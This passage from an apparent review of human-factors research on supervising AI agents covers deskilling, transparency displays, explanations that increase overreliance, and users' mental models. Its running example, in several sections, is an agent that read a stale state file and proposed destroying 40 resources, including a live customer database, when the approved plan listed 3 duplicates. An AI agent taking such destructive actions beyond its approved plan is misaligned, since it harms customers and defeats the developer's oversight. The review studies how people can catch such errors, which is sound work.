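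A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
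|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group found reliably fewer polyps after they stopped using the AI than before they started. The less experienced doctors did better while they used it, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no reliable gain once the doctors stopped.

The trial weakens the case for rapid loss of skill but does not rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise. The software did not help them even while it was on, so they may never have come to depend on it. The trial had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The two studies also measured different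 things, polyps of this size and adenomas, so they do not directly contradict each other.

AI might even help people who are still learning. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later got better results working independently than doctors who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could easily explain this.

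These results leave the effect on developers uncertain. An endoscopist using this software still steers the instrument and examines the whole bowel, while a developer may hand an agent the entire task. The developer then gets much less practice, so the colonoscopy studies may understate the risk to developers.

### Keeping people active

**Intermediate automation.** Endsley and Kiris found that people recovered better when they kept part of the decision, but later results were mixed. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, compared ten ways of dividing a simulated control task. People recovered worse from a failure if the machine had been carrying out the actions. But their awareness was higher when the machine had been choosing among the options, the reverse of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Onnasch and colleagues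 found no middle level that gives the benefits of automation without the drawbacks, and recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery matters.

Clicking "approve" may not count as involvement in this sense, since the agent has already chosen the action. A developer could instead choose among two or three ways to remove the duplicates before the agent recommends one. This takes longer and can make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators did worse with a computer aid because they still made their own decisions and then had to check the computer's as well.

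The most direct evidence that periodic manual work helps people monitor automation comes from an experiment that Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy published in 1996. As in the 1993 experiment on complacency, an automated routine watched the engines, and people at first missed most of its failures. Some of them then watched the engines themselves for 10 minutes. When the routine took over again, they caught more of its failures than people who had not done the task manually.

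The experiment shows a benefit within one session but gives little evidence about skill over months or years. To maintain skill over the long term, Bainbridge proposed that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where this was impractical. A software team could have developers occasionally carry out a migration by hand and regularly restore a database from its backup. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

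**Adaptive allocation.** A system can also change how much it does according to the person's condition. In the 1996 experiment, handing the engine task back only to people who were monitoring poorly also worked. But a system that waits for poor performance reacts after the person has missed something, so Griffiths and colleagues asked whether people's own ratings could give an earlier warning. Students who reported more fatigue or workload than usual later resolved fewer of the conflicts that the automation had missed.

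Trust predicted performance less consistently. Students who trusted the automation more than usual resolved more of the missed conflicts, but in the group's earlier experiment, higher trust led to slower responses. Fatigue also gives designers a hard choice, because a tired person may need the machine to do more to cope, but will then be less engaged when it fails.

Where stopping is simple and cheap, Bainbridge preferred an automatic shutdown to a hurried human takeover. AI agents can often stop too, because a half-finished migration can usually wait, unlike a car in traffic. An agent that meets an unexpected state file could stop, leave everything as it is, and give the developer time to understand the situation, just as plant operators used to take a quarter of an hour before a shift to see what the plant was doing.

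## How much of its state and reasoning an AI should show

An agent that stops before a risky step gives the developer time to think, but the developer still needs the right information. Transparency is the extent to which a system shows users its state, reasons, predictions and uncertainty. Experiments partly support using more transparency to help people who have lost track of what an automated system is doing, but the extra information takes time to read and can lead people to accept a mistake.

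### The SAT model

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the best-known guide to what an agent should show, the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, in 2014. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe its three levels, which match Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection. Suppose the developer's agent is about to remove leftovers and has loaded an old state file by mistake:

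| Level | What the agent shows | What the developer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goal and plan | Goal: remove duplicates. Next step: destroy all 40 resources in the state file dated 3 March |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Everything in this file is a duplicate. One command leaves fewer remnants than 40 separate deletions |
| 3 | Its predictions and its uncertainty | No effect on customers expected. The agent has not checked whether the file is current |

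The levels are independent, so a display can show predictions without reasoning. Grigorev's agent gave him a reason for its destroy command (level 2), but he needed to know that the state file had changed (level 1) and that the command would delete the live platform (level 3).

The table also shows a weakness in the model. An agent that has misunderstood the situation will make a wrong prediction and may display it with confidence. Facts that the interface reads directly from the cloud account, such as when a customer last used the database, do not depend on the agent's understanding, so they are a better check on that understanding.

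In the 2018 version of the model, information also flows from the person to the agent. For example, a developer who sees that the agent is rushing to meet a deadline can tell it that the deadline no longer applies.

### Starting from the user's decision

SAT lists kinds of information but does not specify which facts a particular user needs. Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of MIT addressed this in 2022 with the Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI). Designers first identify what the user needs to know, for example with the goal-directed task analysis described earlier. They sort these needs into what the AI did, why it did it, and what it will do next or would do in other circumstances. Finally, they choose an explanation for each need and test it by asking users factual questions, much as SAGAT does.

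People may need different explanations of the same action. A developer approving a deletion needs to know what it will destroy and whether a backup would survive. A colleague who investigates the next morning needs to know which file the agent read and when. Someone deciding whether to use the agent again may want to know if it would have stopped if the file had been named differently.

Koen van de Merwe used a similar approach in his doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, which concerns ships that steer themselves to avoid collisions. He observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they need to know, turned the results into layers of information, and refined the displays in workshops with five navigators before testing them.

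### Does showing more help?

Several early tests of SAT used a simulated planner that recommended how to deploy unmanned vehicles. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) compared three versions of the planner's display. The first showed only the basic plan, the second added reasoning, and the third also added predictions and uncertainty. The planner was wrong in three of every eight missions. People were best at accepting its good plans and rejecting its bad ones when they used the third version, and they took no longer and reported no more workload. In a follow-up experiment, people again did best with the fullest display, but they responded more slowly.

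Adding information did not always help in the other experiments that Chen and colleagues review. People watching a robot that carried supplies for soldiers understood its reasoning better when they also saw its predictions (η² of about 0.06, a medium effect), but information about its uncertainty brought no further gain. In another experiment, people guided a convoy with advice from an agent called RoboLeader while doing several other tasks. They were less likely to accept its advice uncritically when it gave a reason for a change of route, such as dense fog ahead. When it also gave the age of the report ("1 hour"), they did about as badly as people given no reason. Chen and colleagues suspect that the age was hard to interpret, since fog reported an hour ago might have cleared.

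The broadest evidence comes from a review of 17 experiments by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. Only two of them found that transparency increased workload. The results depended on what people had to do:

- People who responded to an agent's proposals mostly became better at telling good proposals from bad ones, without more workload.
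- People who supervised an agent and could step in tended to have better situation awareness and performance.
- People who only monitored an agent showed no clear pattern, and few of these studies measured performance.

A permission prompt is a proposal, so it falls into the most favourable group, while a running log that the developer watches falls into the least certain one.

Where the information appears may also matter. Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, one of the 17, reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear simulator. In the first two, the displays showed the activity of small automatic controllers, partly next to the equipment they controlled, and crews responded faster and noticed more deviations. In the third, an automated system ran whole procedures and separate screens showed its activity.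 Crews detected fewer deviations with those screens than without them. The screens may have drawn attention away from the plant, but the third experiment also used a different kind of automation, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of placement.

Most of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, and their statistics were too uneven for van de Merwe and colleagues to combine. Rajabiyazdi combined ten comparable studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still help in some conditions and harm in others, as the individual experiments suggest.

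*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 34 professional ship navigators viewed 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, with a system that plans how to avoid collisions. Four versions of the display varied in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. It also prevented the loss of comprehension that complex traffic otherwise caused.

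Navigators took longer to understand what the system was going to do when the display showed its reasoning. They had only one system to interpret, so they could give it their attention, but the delay would matter if a collision were seconds away.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment that measured acceptance of good advice separately from rejection of bad advice. In it, 131 students chose between two vehicles for each of 200 missions, with an adviser that was right 75% of the time. On half of the missions, the display also showed how the adviser had calculated its scores. On those missions, students accepted more of the good advice (partial η² = 0.34, where 0.14 counts as large), decided faster and reported less workload, but they did not reject more of the bad advice. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity improved, but their criterion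 also shifted towards agreement.

The design of the display may explain this. When the adviser overlooked something, such as rain on the route, the symbol for it was missing from the chart. To catch the mistake, students had to compare the chart with the map and notice what was missing. The adviser's stated confidence did not help overall either. When the adviser was only "somewhat" confident, students rejected more bad advice but also more good advice.

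### The US Army study

The main recent evidence against transparency comes from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 army pilots track a target, watch warning lights, manage fuel and answer radio calls, all at once. An automated system could take over any of these tasks when it estimated the pilot was overloaded. In the transparent condition, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would act. In the opaque condition, pilots saw only the switches for each task. The system either suggested a handover or imposed it. Every pilot completed all four combinations of display and handover, for ten minutes each.

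Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload, with a large effect on a combined measure (η² = 0.35, p = 0.002), and recommend opaque displays as the default for demanding flight. Their own averages make this hard to accept. The figures below combine suggested and imposed handovers:

| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Workload as pilots rated it (0–100) | 61 | 61 |
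| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for watching the warning lights | 65 | 67 |
| Comprehension questions (0–1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Projection questions (0–1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

The pilots' ratings did not differ (p = 0.77). Of the ten workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed reliably between displays. Vogl and colleagues describe both as worse with the panel, but they also say that higher scores mean better performance, and the printed averages are higher with the panel. The averages for projection also contradict their description, which says it was better without the panel. Either the averages or the interpretation must be wrong, and until they clarify which, the study is weak evidence that transparency increases workload.

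The lower comprehension scores do match their account. They were plausibly lower because the panel, which explained why the automation might step in, contained little that helped with the four tasks. In SEEV terms, it was one more area competing for the pilots' visual attention. The navigators' display, by contrast, showed the information they needed to make their judgement.

The results were clearer for control over handovers. Pilots scored about 0.84 on comprehension when they decided on each handover themselves and 0.64 when the system imposed it. Part of this gap may come from a question about which tasks had recently been automated, since people remember that more easily if they pressed the switch. Still, the result fits Endsley and Kiris's finding that people understand more when they take part in decisions.

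### How explanations persuade people

A display can leave workload unchanged and still mislead. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), in experiments where 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some people also saw the weight the model gave to each feature of the apartment. People who saw the weights of a model with few features were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow it more closely. When the model made a large mistake, people who saw the weights were worse at noticing and correcting it. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had overloaded them.

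Language models explain themselves in fluent prose, which people may find more convincing than a table of weights. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of such explanations on 308 people, using answers produced with chatbots in mid-2024. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half of the time. Theta's answers came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two and show how often people would be right if Theta were more or less reliable.

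| Theta's response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People correct if Theta is right 50% of the time | People correct if Theta is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though people clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. Agreement with wrong answers was high because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's errors often matched what people already believed.

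The calculated columns show why designers can reasonably disagree about explanations. When a system is reliable, an explanation raises overall accuracy because it leads people to accept many right answers. When the system is often wrong, overall accuracy is higher with sources alone. For an agent that might delete a live database, the column for wrong answers matters more than the average.

Explanations also discouraged people from asking follow-up questions. When an answer was wrong, the likelihood that people would want to ask one was 65% without an explanation or sources, and 28% with an explanation. A developer who reads a tidy reason for a deletion may likewise feel no need to ask more about it.

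Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South Americans at more than two thirds, but then gave its population as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations had a contradiction, and the researchers did not add them deliberately, so the result may partly reflect those particular questions. The contradictions were also easy to spot because each was within a single paragraph, whereas one between the second and ninetieth steps of an agent's log would be harder to notice.

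A language model's written reasoning may not show what actually drove its answer or action.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations often persuade people of errors, but they sometimes help. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the person verify the answer, and that how faithfully it describes the AI's reasoning is largely irrelevant. The paper compares 29 tasks from earlier studies. People and AI together did better than either alone in all five tasks where the explanation let people verify the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the AI's advice and confidence were enough without an explanation.

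Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps when it lets people check the AI's answer. In their best example, an AI says whether a maze has an exit. Finding out takes a long search, but anyone can check a path that the AI has drawn through the maze. A list of the features that led the AI to say "yes" would not help them check. The results Fok and Weld reviewed fit this argument well, but they already knew those results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, so the argument needs a test that varies the ease of checking directly.

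Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran such a test in five studies with 731 people solving mazes. They treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of doing the task or checking the AI against the risk of accepting its answer. Explanations made no difference in easy mazes, which matches most earlier research, but they reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where checking a path was much less work than finding one. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money.

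An example with invented numbers shows how this could work for the developer, assuming that a check finds every error. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent has copied a table wrongly, and that a bad copy would take 60 minutes to repair. Accepting the copy unchecked then leads to 3 minutes of repair on average. Copying the table by hand takes 20 minutes, and working through the agent's account of what it did takes 10, so the developer accepts the copy unchecked. If the agent instead shows the number of rows in both databases and a comparison of their contents, checking takes one minute and becomes the fastest option.

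The account also predicts that a good explanation will fail when the user thinks an error is too unlikely to be worth checking for. If thirty successful copies have led the developer to put the chance of error at 1%, accepting without a check leads to only 0.6 minutes of repairs on average, so even a one-minute check seems wasteful. A prompt can change this by stating what is at stake. The loss of a live database might take 3,000 minutes to repair. Even a 1% risk of that means an average of 30 minutes of repairs, which is longer than either checking or doing the work by hand would take.

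Some claims are hard to make checkable. An agent can show a developer that a new table matches the old one, but it can hardly show that nobody will ever need the old one. For claims like this, an undo option protects the developer better than a longer explanation.

Designers can also use methods called cognitive forcing functions to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people replaced ingredients to make meals healthier. People had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it. Together, the three methods reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation.

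However, as Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise the results, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, and forcing also made them follow less of the AI's good advice. The benefit of forcing was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least. Forcing a decision at every prompt would probably annoy users until they turned the prompts off, so it would make more sense to use forcing only for the few actions that cannot be undone.

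### Amount, order and layers

These results favour short prompts made of facts that the developer can check. For the deletion in the running example, a prompt might contain three lines:

- This command deletes 40 resources, including a database that customers used two minutes ago.
- The plan you approved listed 3 duplicates.
- Backups that would survive: none found.

Each line could link to its evidence, such as the access log or the approved plan. The first two lines also show a contradiction (40 against 3) that the developer would otherwise have to find in the log. The interface should take such facts from the cloud account and the saved plan where it can. It should leave out items that would not change anyone's decision and items that users cannot interpret, such as the age of the fog report.

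The interface should show the facts before the agent's recommendation and reasons, so that the developer can form a view first. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which people who saw the AI's answer first kept their own answers too close to it. For an irreversible step, the interface could also hide the "approve" button until the developer names the database they expect to lose. The wording of explanations matters too. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat, 2022) reports an online experiment with 180 people in which explanations describing the situation had a more positive effect than explanations prescribing what to do.

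The AI's reasoning belongs in a second layer, one click away, where a developer who doubts the proposal can read it and others can skip it. The full log can go in a third layer for investigations. But few people open such layers, as Kim and colleagues' experiment found with source links, so anything that could reverse the decision should be in the first layer. The nuclear experiments also suggest putting the first layer where the person is already working, such as beside the code or in the prompt, rather than on a separate dashboard.

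How much an AI should show also depends on how long the user has to respond. A paused agent can show the developer its evidence and wait, while a system that needs an answer within seconds should show only the action, its consequence and how to stop it, then show its reasoning afterwards.

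## Mental models: how users learn what an AI does and where it fails

A permission prompt can show the developer what the agent is about to do, but not what the agent tends to get wrong. The developer learns that over weeks of use, building what psychologists call a mental model of the agent, and this affects which prompts they read closely.

### From Craik to Norman

According to Schulz's *From Mental Models to Algorithmic Imaginaries to Co-Constructive Mental Models*, Craik's original theory divided thinking into three steps. A person translates events into symbols, reasons with them, and translates the result back into a prediction about the world. This works if the parts of the model relate to each other as the parts of the real process do.

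In 1983 the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird used the idea of mental models to explain how people reason. He argued that people imagine a situation in which the facts they know are true, draw a conclusion from it, and then look for another situation that fits the facts but not the conclusion. Many mistakes happen because people stop at the first situation. For example, a developer who knows that a backup is on the same server as either the test database or the live one may picture it with the test database and never consider that it could be with the live one.

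Designers mostly use the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's version of mental models. In *Cognitive Engineering* (1986), he distinguished the designer's idea of a system (the Design Model) from the user's idea of it (the User's Model). The System Image is everything the user can see of the system, including its screens, manuals and error messages. Users build their model from the System Image alone, so a designer who wants to correct a misunderstanding has to change what the system presents. For example, the reason Grigorev's agent gave for its destroy command was part of the System Image, and that reason fitted his belief that the command would remove only duplicates.

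In a 1983 chapter in *Mental Models*, Norman observed that users' models are incomplete, that people forget the details, and that people have great difficulty "running" the models in their heads. He did not expect the models to be accurate; they only have to work well enough for the task. He also thought a clear model was easy to design for a specialised tool such as a spreadsheet, but "perhaps undoable" for a general-purpose system with an almost unlimited range of uses.

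Language models fit that second description. They also pose a problem that Norman did not face, because the designers of a product built on a language model have no complete model of it themselves, as Hoefer points out in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development* (2025). Schulz makes a related objection to Norman's scheme, that it gives the developer's view priority over the user's. That priority matters little for a spreadsheet, whose designers know what it does. But a language model's designers may have wrong expectations too, so researchers have to compare users' expectations with what the system actually does.

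### Knowing how a device works

A functional model covers what a system does and when, while a structural model covers how it works inside. According to UC Irvine's *Mental models* course notes, functional models suit everyday use and structural models help when the system breaks down, but people rarely acquire a structural model from use alone.

*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) reports the classic test of whether knowing how a device works inside helps people learn to use it. Forty people learned ten procedures for operating a panel of switches and buttons, usually to make a light flash. Two procedures were for normal operation and eight were for faults. Half the participants first studied a diagram of what was supposedly inside the panel. It presented the panel as the controls of a weapon on the starship *Enterprise*, with power flowing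 through a booster and one of two accumulators to the weapon. The other half learned the same procedures by rote.

| Result | Studied the diagram | Learned by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct procedures across three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Used a shortcut where one existed, a week later | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

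Learning the diagram took 19 minutes on average and saved less than 13 minutes of training, so it was worthwhile only in later use. It also caused some errors. People who had studied it were more likely to conclude that the device was broken without trying the firing button. This mistake made up 28% of their errors, compared with 5% of the other group's.

In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves. On their first run through the faults, those who knew the diagram needed about 9 actions per fault and the others about 23. By their last run, both groups needed about 8. The people without a structural model caught up by trial and error, which is harmless on a laboratory panel but may be disastrous on a live database.

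Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowledge of how a device works helps only if people can infer from it what to do. That knowledge can be quite shallow. Their diagram, for example, never explained how an accumulator works. Kieras reports in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* that the *Star Trek* story told about the device did not matter either. By this standard, telling a developer that an agent is a neural network that predicts text does little good. Telling them that Terraform deletes whatever the state file lists is much more useful, because they can infer that they should check the file first.

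### Finding out what users believe

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they have to elicit it by getting people to express it in a form others can examine. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, sort the methods into several families. The scoring and weaknesses below are typical.

| Method | What the person does | How researchers can score it | Weakness |
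|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Answers open questions about the system | Raters classify the statements | A question can give people an idea they did not have |
| Think-aloud | Says what they are thinking while using it | Raters count the reasons given for each action | Talking may change how people work |
| Teach-back | Explains the system to someone else | Raters compare the explanation with a list of correct facts | Favours people who explain things well |
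| Diagram | Draws the parts and their connections | Raters check each part and link | Shows structure better than behaviour |
| Prediction task | Says what the system will do with new inputs | Share of predictions that come true | Does not show the reasoning |

In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 studies and found that researchers chose their methods for studying mental models more by the type of AI and the habits of their field than by any theory. Sanchez and colleagues warn that results from different methods are hard to compare because each method assumes something different about what a mental model is.

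Prediction tasks come closest to measuring what an overseer needs, but their scores can be misleading. If an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, someone who always predicts that it will be right scores 90% without knowing anything about its errors. Researchers should separately report what share of the AI's errors people predicted and how often they predicted an error when the AI was right. These are the hit rate and false-alarm rate of signal detection theory, which can be used to calculate a person's sensitivity to the AI's errors.

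People's actions can also reveal beliefs they would not think to mention. Kieras and Bovair counted button presses that made no sense if one knew the diagram, such as those made with the power off. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) similarly argues that the record of how someone plays a game with an AI gives evidence of their mental model beyond their conscious answers. A company could compare which of an agent's actions developers check with which ones went wrong.

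Asking people how well they understand a system is the least reliable way to find out. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write a step-by-step explanation of how each one works, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was weaker for facts such as capital cities, and they found little or no sign of it for procedures. People seem to mistake familiarity with a device, and the ability to use it, for knowledge of how it works.

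A developer who uses an agent every day is likely to overestimate how well they understand it, so a survey that asks "do you understand how the agent decides what to delete?" will probably produce inflated answers. It would be better to ask developers to write down how the agent decides, and then score their explanations. Writing the explanation may also help developers notice what they do not know before it causes a problem.

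### Does teaching users help?

In 2012, Todd Kulesza and colleagues studied users' mental models of a music recommender that listeners could correct. Sixty-two people used it for several days, half of them after a short lesson on how it chose songs. The lesson gave them more accurate mental models. The people whose models improved most were also more likely to get the recommender to play what they wanted. The researchers assigned the lesson at random but not the amount of improvement, so differences in people's interest or ability may explain part of this second result.

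In 2013, Kulesza's group asked what an explanation of a recommender should contain. They distinguished soundness, which is how truthfully an explanation describes the system, from completeness, which is how much of the system it covers. Suppose an agent decides which tables are duplicates by comparing their names and sizes. The explanation "I compare the names" is sound but incomplete because it omits the sizes. "I check the names, sizes and contents of all tables" sounds more thorough but is unsound because the agent never looks at the contents.

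The group gave 17 people explanations of a recommender that varied in completeness and soundness. More complete explanations led to better mental models, and people also thought them more worth the effort of reading. Very unsound explanations were more mentally demanding, and people lost trust in them. Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness, although 17 people are too few to establish a ranking. The result is compatible with the short prompts recommended earlier, because people had time to learn about the recommender, whereas a prompt serves one decision. A company could give the full explanation when a developer first sets up the agent and keep the prompts short.

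A more recent experiment had a less encouraging result. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter with an assistant that suggested sentences. Everyone watched a video on how to use the assistant, and for half of them the video also explained how it generated suggestions. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

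People who had seen the longer video understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more mistakes per word (d = 0.67, a medium effect). They had also accepted more faulty suggestions per word. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system made people trust it too much. However, only 42% of the longer-video group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. The researchers found no sign that this difference explained the accepted suggestions, but a study this small could easily miss such an effect. Their eight-person pilot had pointed in the opposite direction.

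Kieras and Bovair's conclusion could reconcile these results. Kulesza's listeners learned what information the recommender used, and from that they could work out how to correct it. The longer video explained how a writer's text shapes the suggestions, but nobody could infer from that where a spelling mistake would appear. This interpretation is after the fact, and a fair test would compare a lesson on how the assistant works with one on where it fails.

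### Learning where an AI fails

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanation, says that a good mental model should cover a system's limits, among other things. For an AI, the most important limit is the error boundary between what it gets right and wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues argue that the success of a human-AI team depends on the person knowing this boundary as well as on the AI's accuracy, because the person has to decide when to override the AI.

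In one experiment, people played a game in which they inspected objects from an imaginary production line. For each object, a player could accept the AI's verdict or work out the answer without it. Players lost more by accepting a wrong verdict than they gained by accepting a right one. The AI's errors followed a hidden rule about features the player could see, such as colour and shape. Players learned more about where the AI failed when the rule was simple, and when the AI failed consistently on the objects the rule covered.

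How much an overseer has to check depends on how predictable an agent's errors are, as well as how many it makes. Suppose an agent copies 100 tables and gets ten wrong. If it fails only on tables that contain time zones, and on every one of them, the developer can catch all ten errors by checking ten tables. If it fails only on tables that contain time zones, but on just half of them, the developer has to check 20. If its errors follow no pattern, the developer has to check all 100.

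Players also found out after each round whether the AI had been right. A developer may learn of a bad copy weeks later or not at all, and someone who has stopped checking gets almost no evidence that their mental model is wrong. The game also used only a few simple features. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors. The general result is plausible for AI agents, but developers probably won't learn where an agent fails as quickly as these players learned where the game's AI failed.

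### Why an update can make things worse

Once users have learned an error boundary, an update can move it. In a second paper from 2019, Bansal and colleagues defined a compatibility score to measure how far an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model got right

Suppose the old model is right on 90 of 100 cases and the new one on 91, and that both are right on 81.

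| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Old model wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

Accuracy has risen by one percentage point, and compatibility is 81 ÷ 90, or 0.90. The new model fixes all ten of the old errors but makes nine new ones, all in cases where users had learned to trust the AI.

A user who knew the old boundary perfectly would accept the AI's answer in the 90 cases it got right and do the other ten correctly by hand, so together they would get all 100 right. If the user kept doing this after the update, nine errors would get through, and the user would do ten cases by hand unnecessarily. The combined result would be worse with the better model, at least until the user learned the new boundary.

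A score of 0.90 is the lowest possible for these two models, because the new one makes only nine errors and all of them are new. If the new model's errors were unrelated to the old one's, the expected score would be 0.91, the same as the new model's accuracy. A compatibility score therefore means little without the new model's accuracy. It also counts every new error equally, whether the AI misnames a column or deletes a database.

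Bansal and colleagues found in experiments that a more accurate but incompatible update could indeed lower the performance of people working with an AI. They also retrained models on three kinds of high-stakes decision and found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates. Their remedy adds a penalty during training for errors on cases that the old model got right:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases the old model got right

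A larger λ preserves more of what users have learned but can reduce accuracy somewhat. That may be worthwhile when errors have serious consequences and users know the old model well. It makes less sense for new users, who have no habits from the old model.

The score works only if each case has one right answer and the model always gives the same answer to the same case, and neither is true of an agent. A company could adapt the score by saving 100 of its own typical tasks and running each one ten times with the old agent and ten times with the new one. A task might count as reliable if the agent succeeds at least nine times. Developers would benefit most from a list of the tasks that were reliable before the update but no longer are, because they have stopped checking those tasks.

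Users can also keep an outdated mental model after a system improves. Hoefer cites research on voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, whose users learned early on how little the assistants could do and did not try more demanding requests after the assistants improved. Similarly, a developer who gave up on using an agent for database work a year ago may still be doing by hand what the agent now does well.

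### Why language models are hard to learn

Language models are very different from the AI in Bansal's game. They may respond differently to the same request, so their error boundary is blurred. A small change of wording can turn a good answer into a bad one, so a user who sees a failure can't tell whether the task or the phrasing caused it. An agent's results also depend on the files and tools available to it at the time.

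Generative AI models are also uneven in ability. In *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) describe the line between what these models can and cannot do as invisible and constantly moving, and say that a model can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks much the same. Several of the weaknesses they list, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", come from models of 2024 and earlier. This supports their point that the line moves, since a user who memorised the list would now be wrong about much of it.

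Under these conditions, experience is a weaker guide than it feels. Suppose the agent has copied thirty tables without an error, and each copy has the same chance of failing. That chance could still be almost 10%, because an agent with that failure rate would copy thirty tables correctly about one time in twenty. The thirty copies are also very little evidence of how the agent will handle a deletion.

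### The models that users bring with them

A language model's behaviour is hard to learn from experience, so users rely heavily on comparisons with things they already know. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy found that the classic division of mental models into functional and structural does not cover all the beliefs that researchers now elicit. Some people understand an AI by comparing it to another technology, and others by comparing it to a person.

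Each comparison leads to some good predictions and some bad ones. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine will expect a precise question to get a better answer, which is often true, but may also assume that every answer exists in a document somewhere. Someone who thinks of it as a colleague will explain the background to a request, which usually helps, but may also expect its abilities to be distributed like a person's, so that if it can write a complex program, it can follow a simple instruction. Saßmannshausen and Wagener argue that mental models based on ordinary software and on human colleagues both fail for this reason. A later section covers whether users think an AI has a mind.

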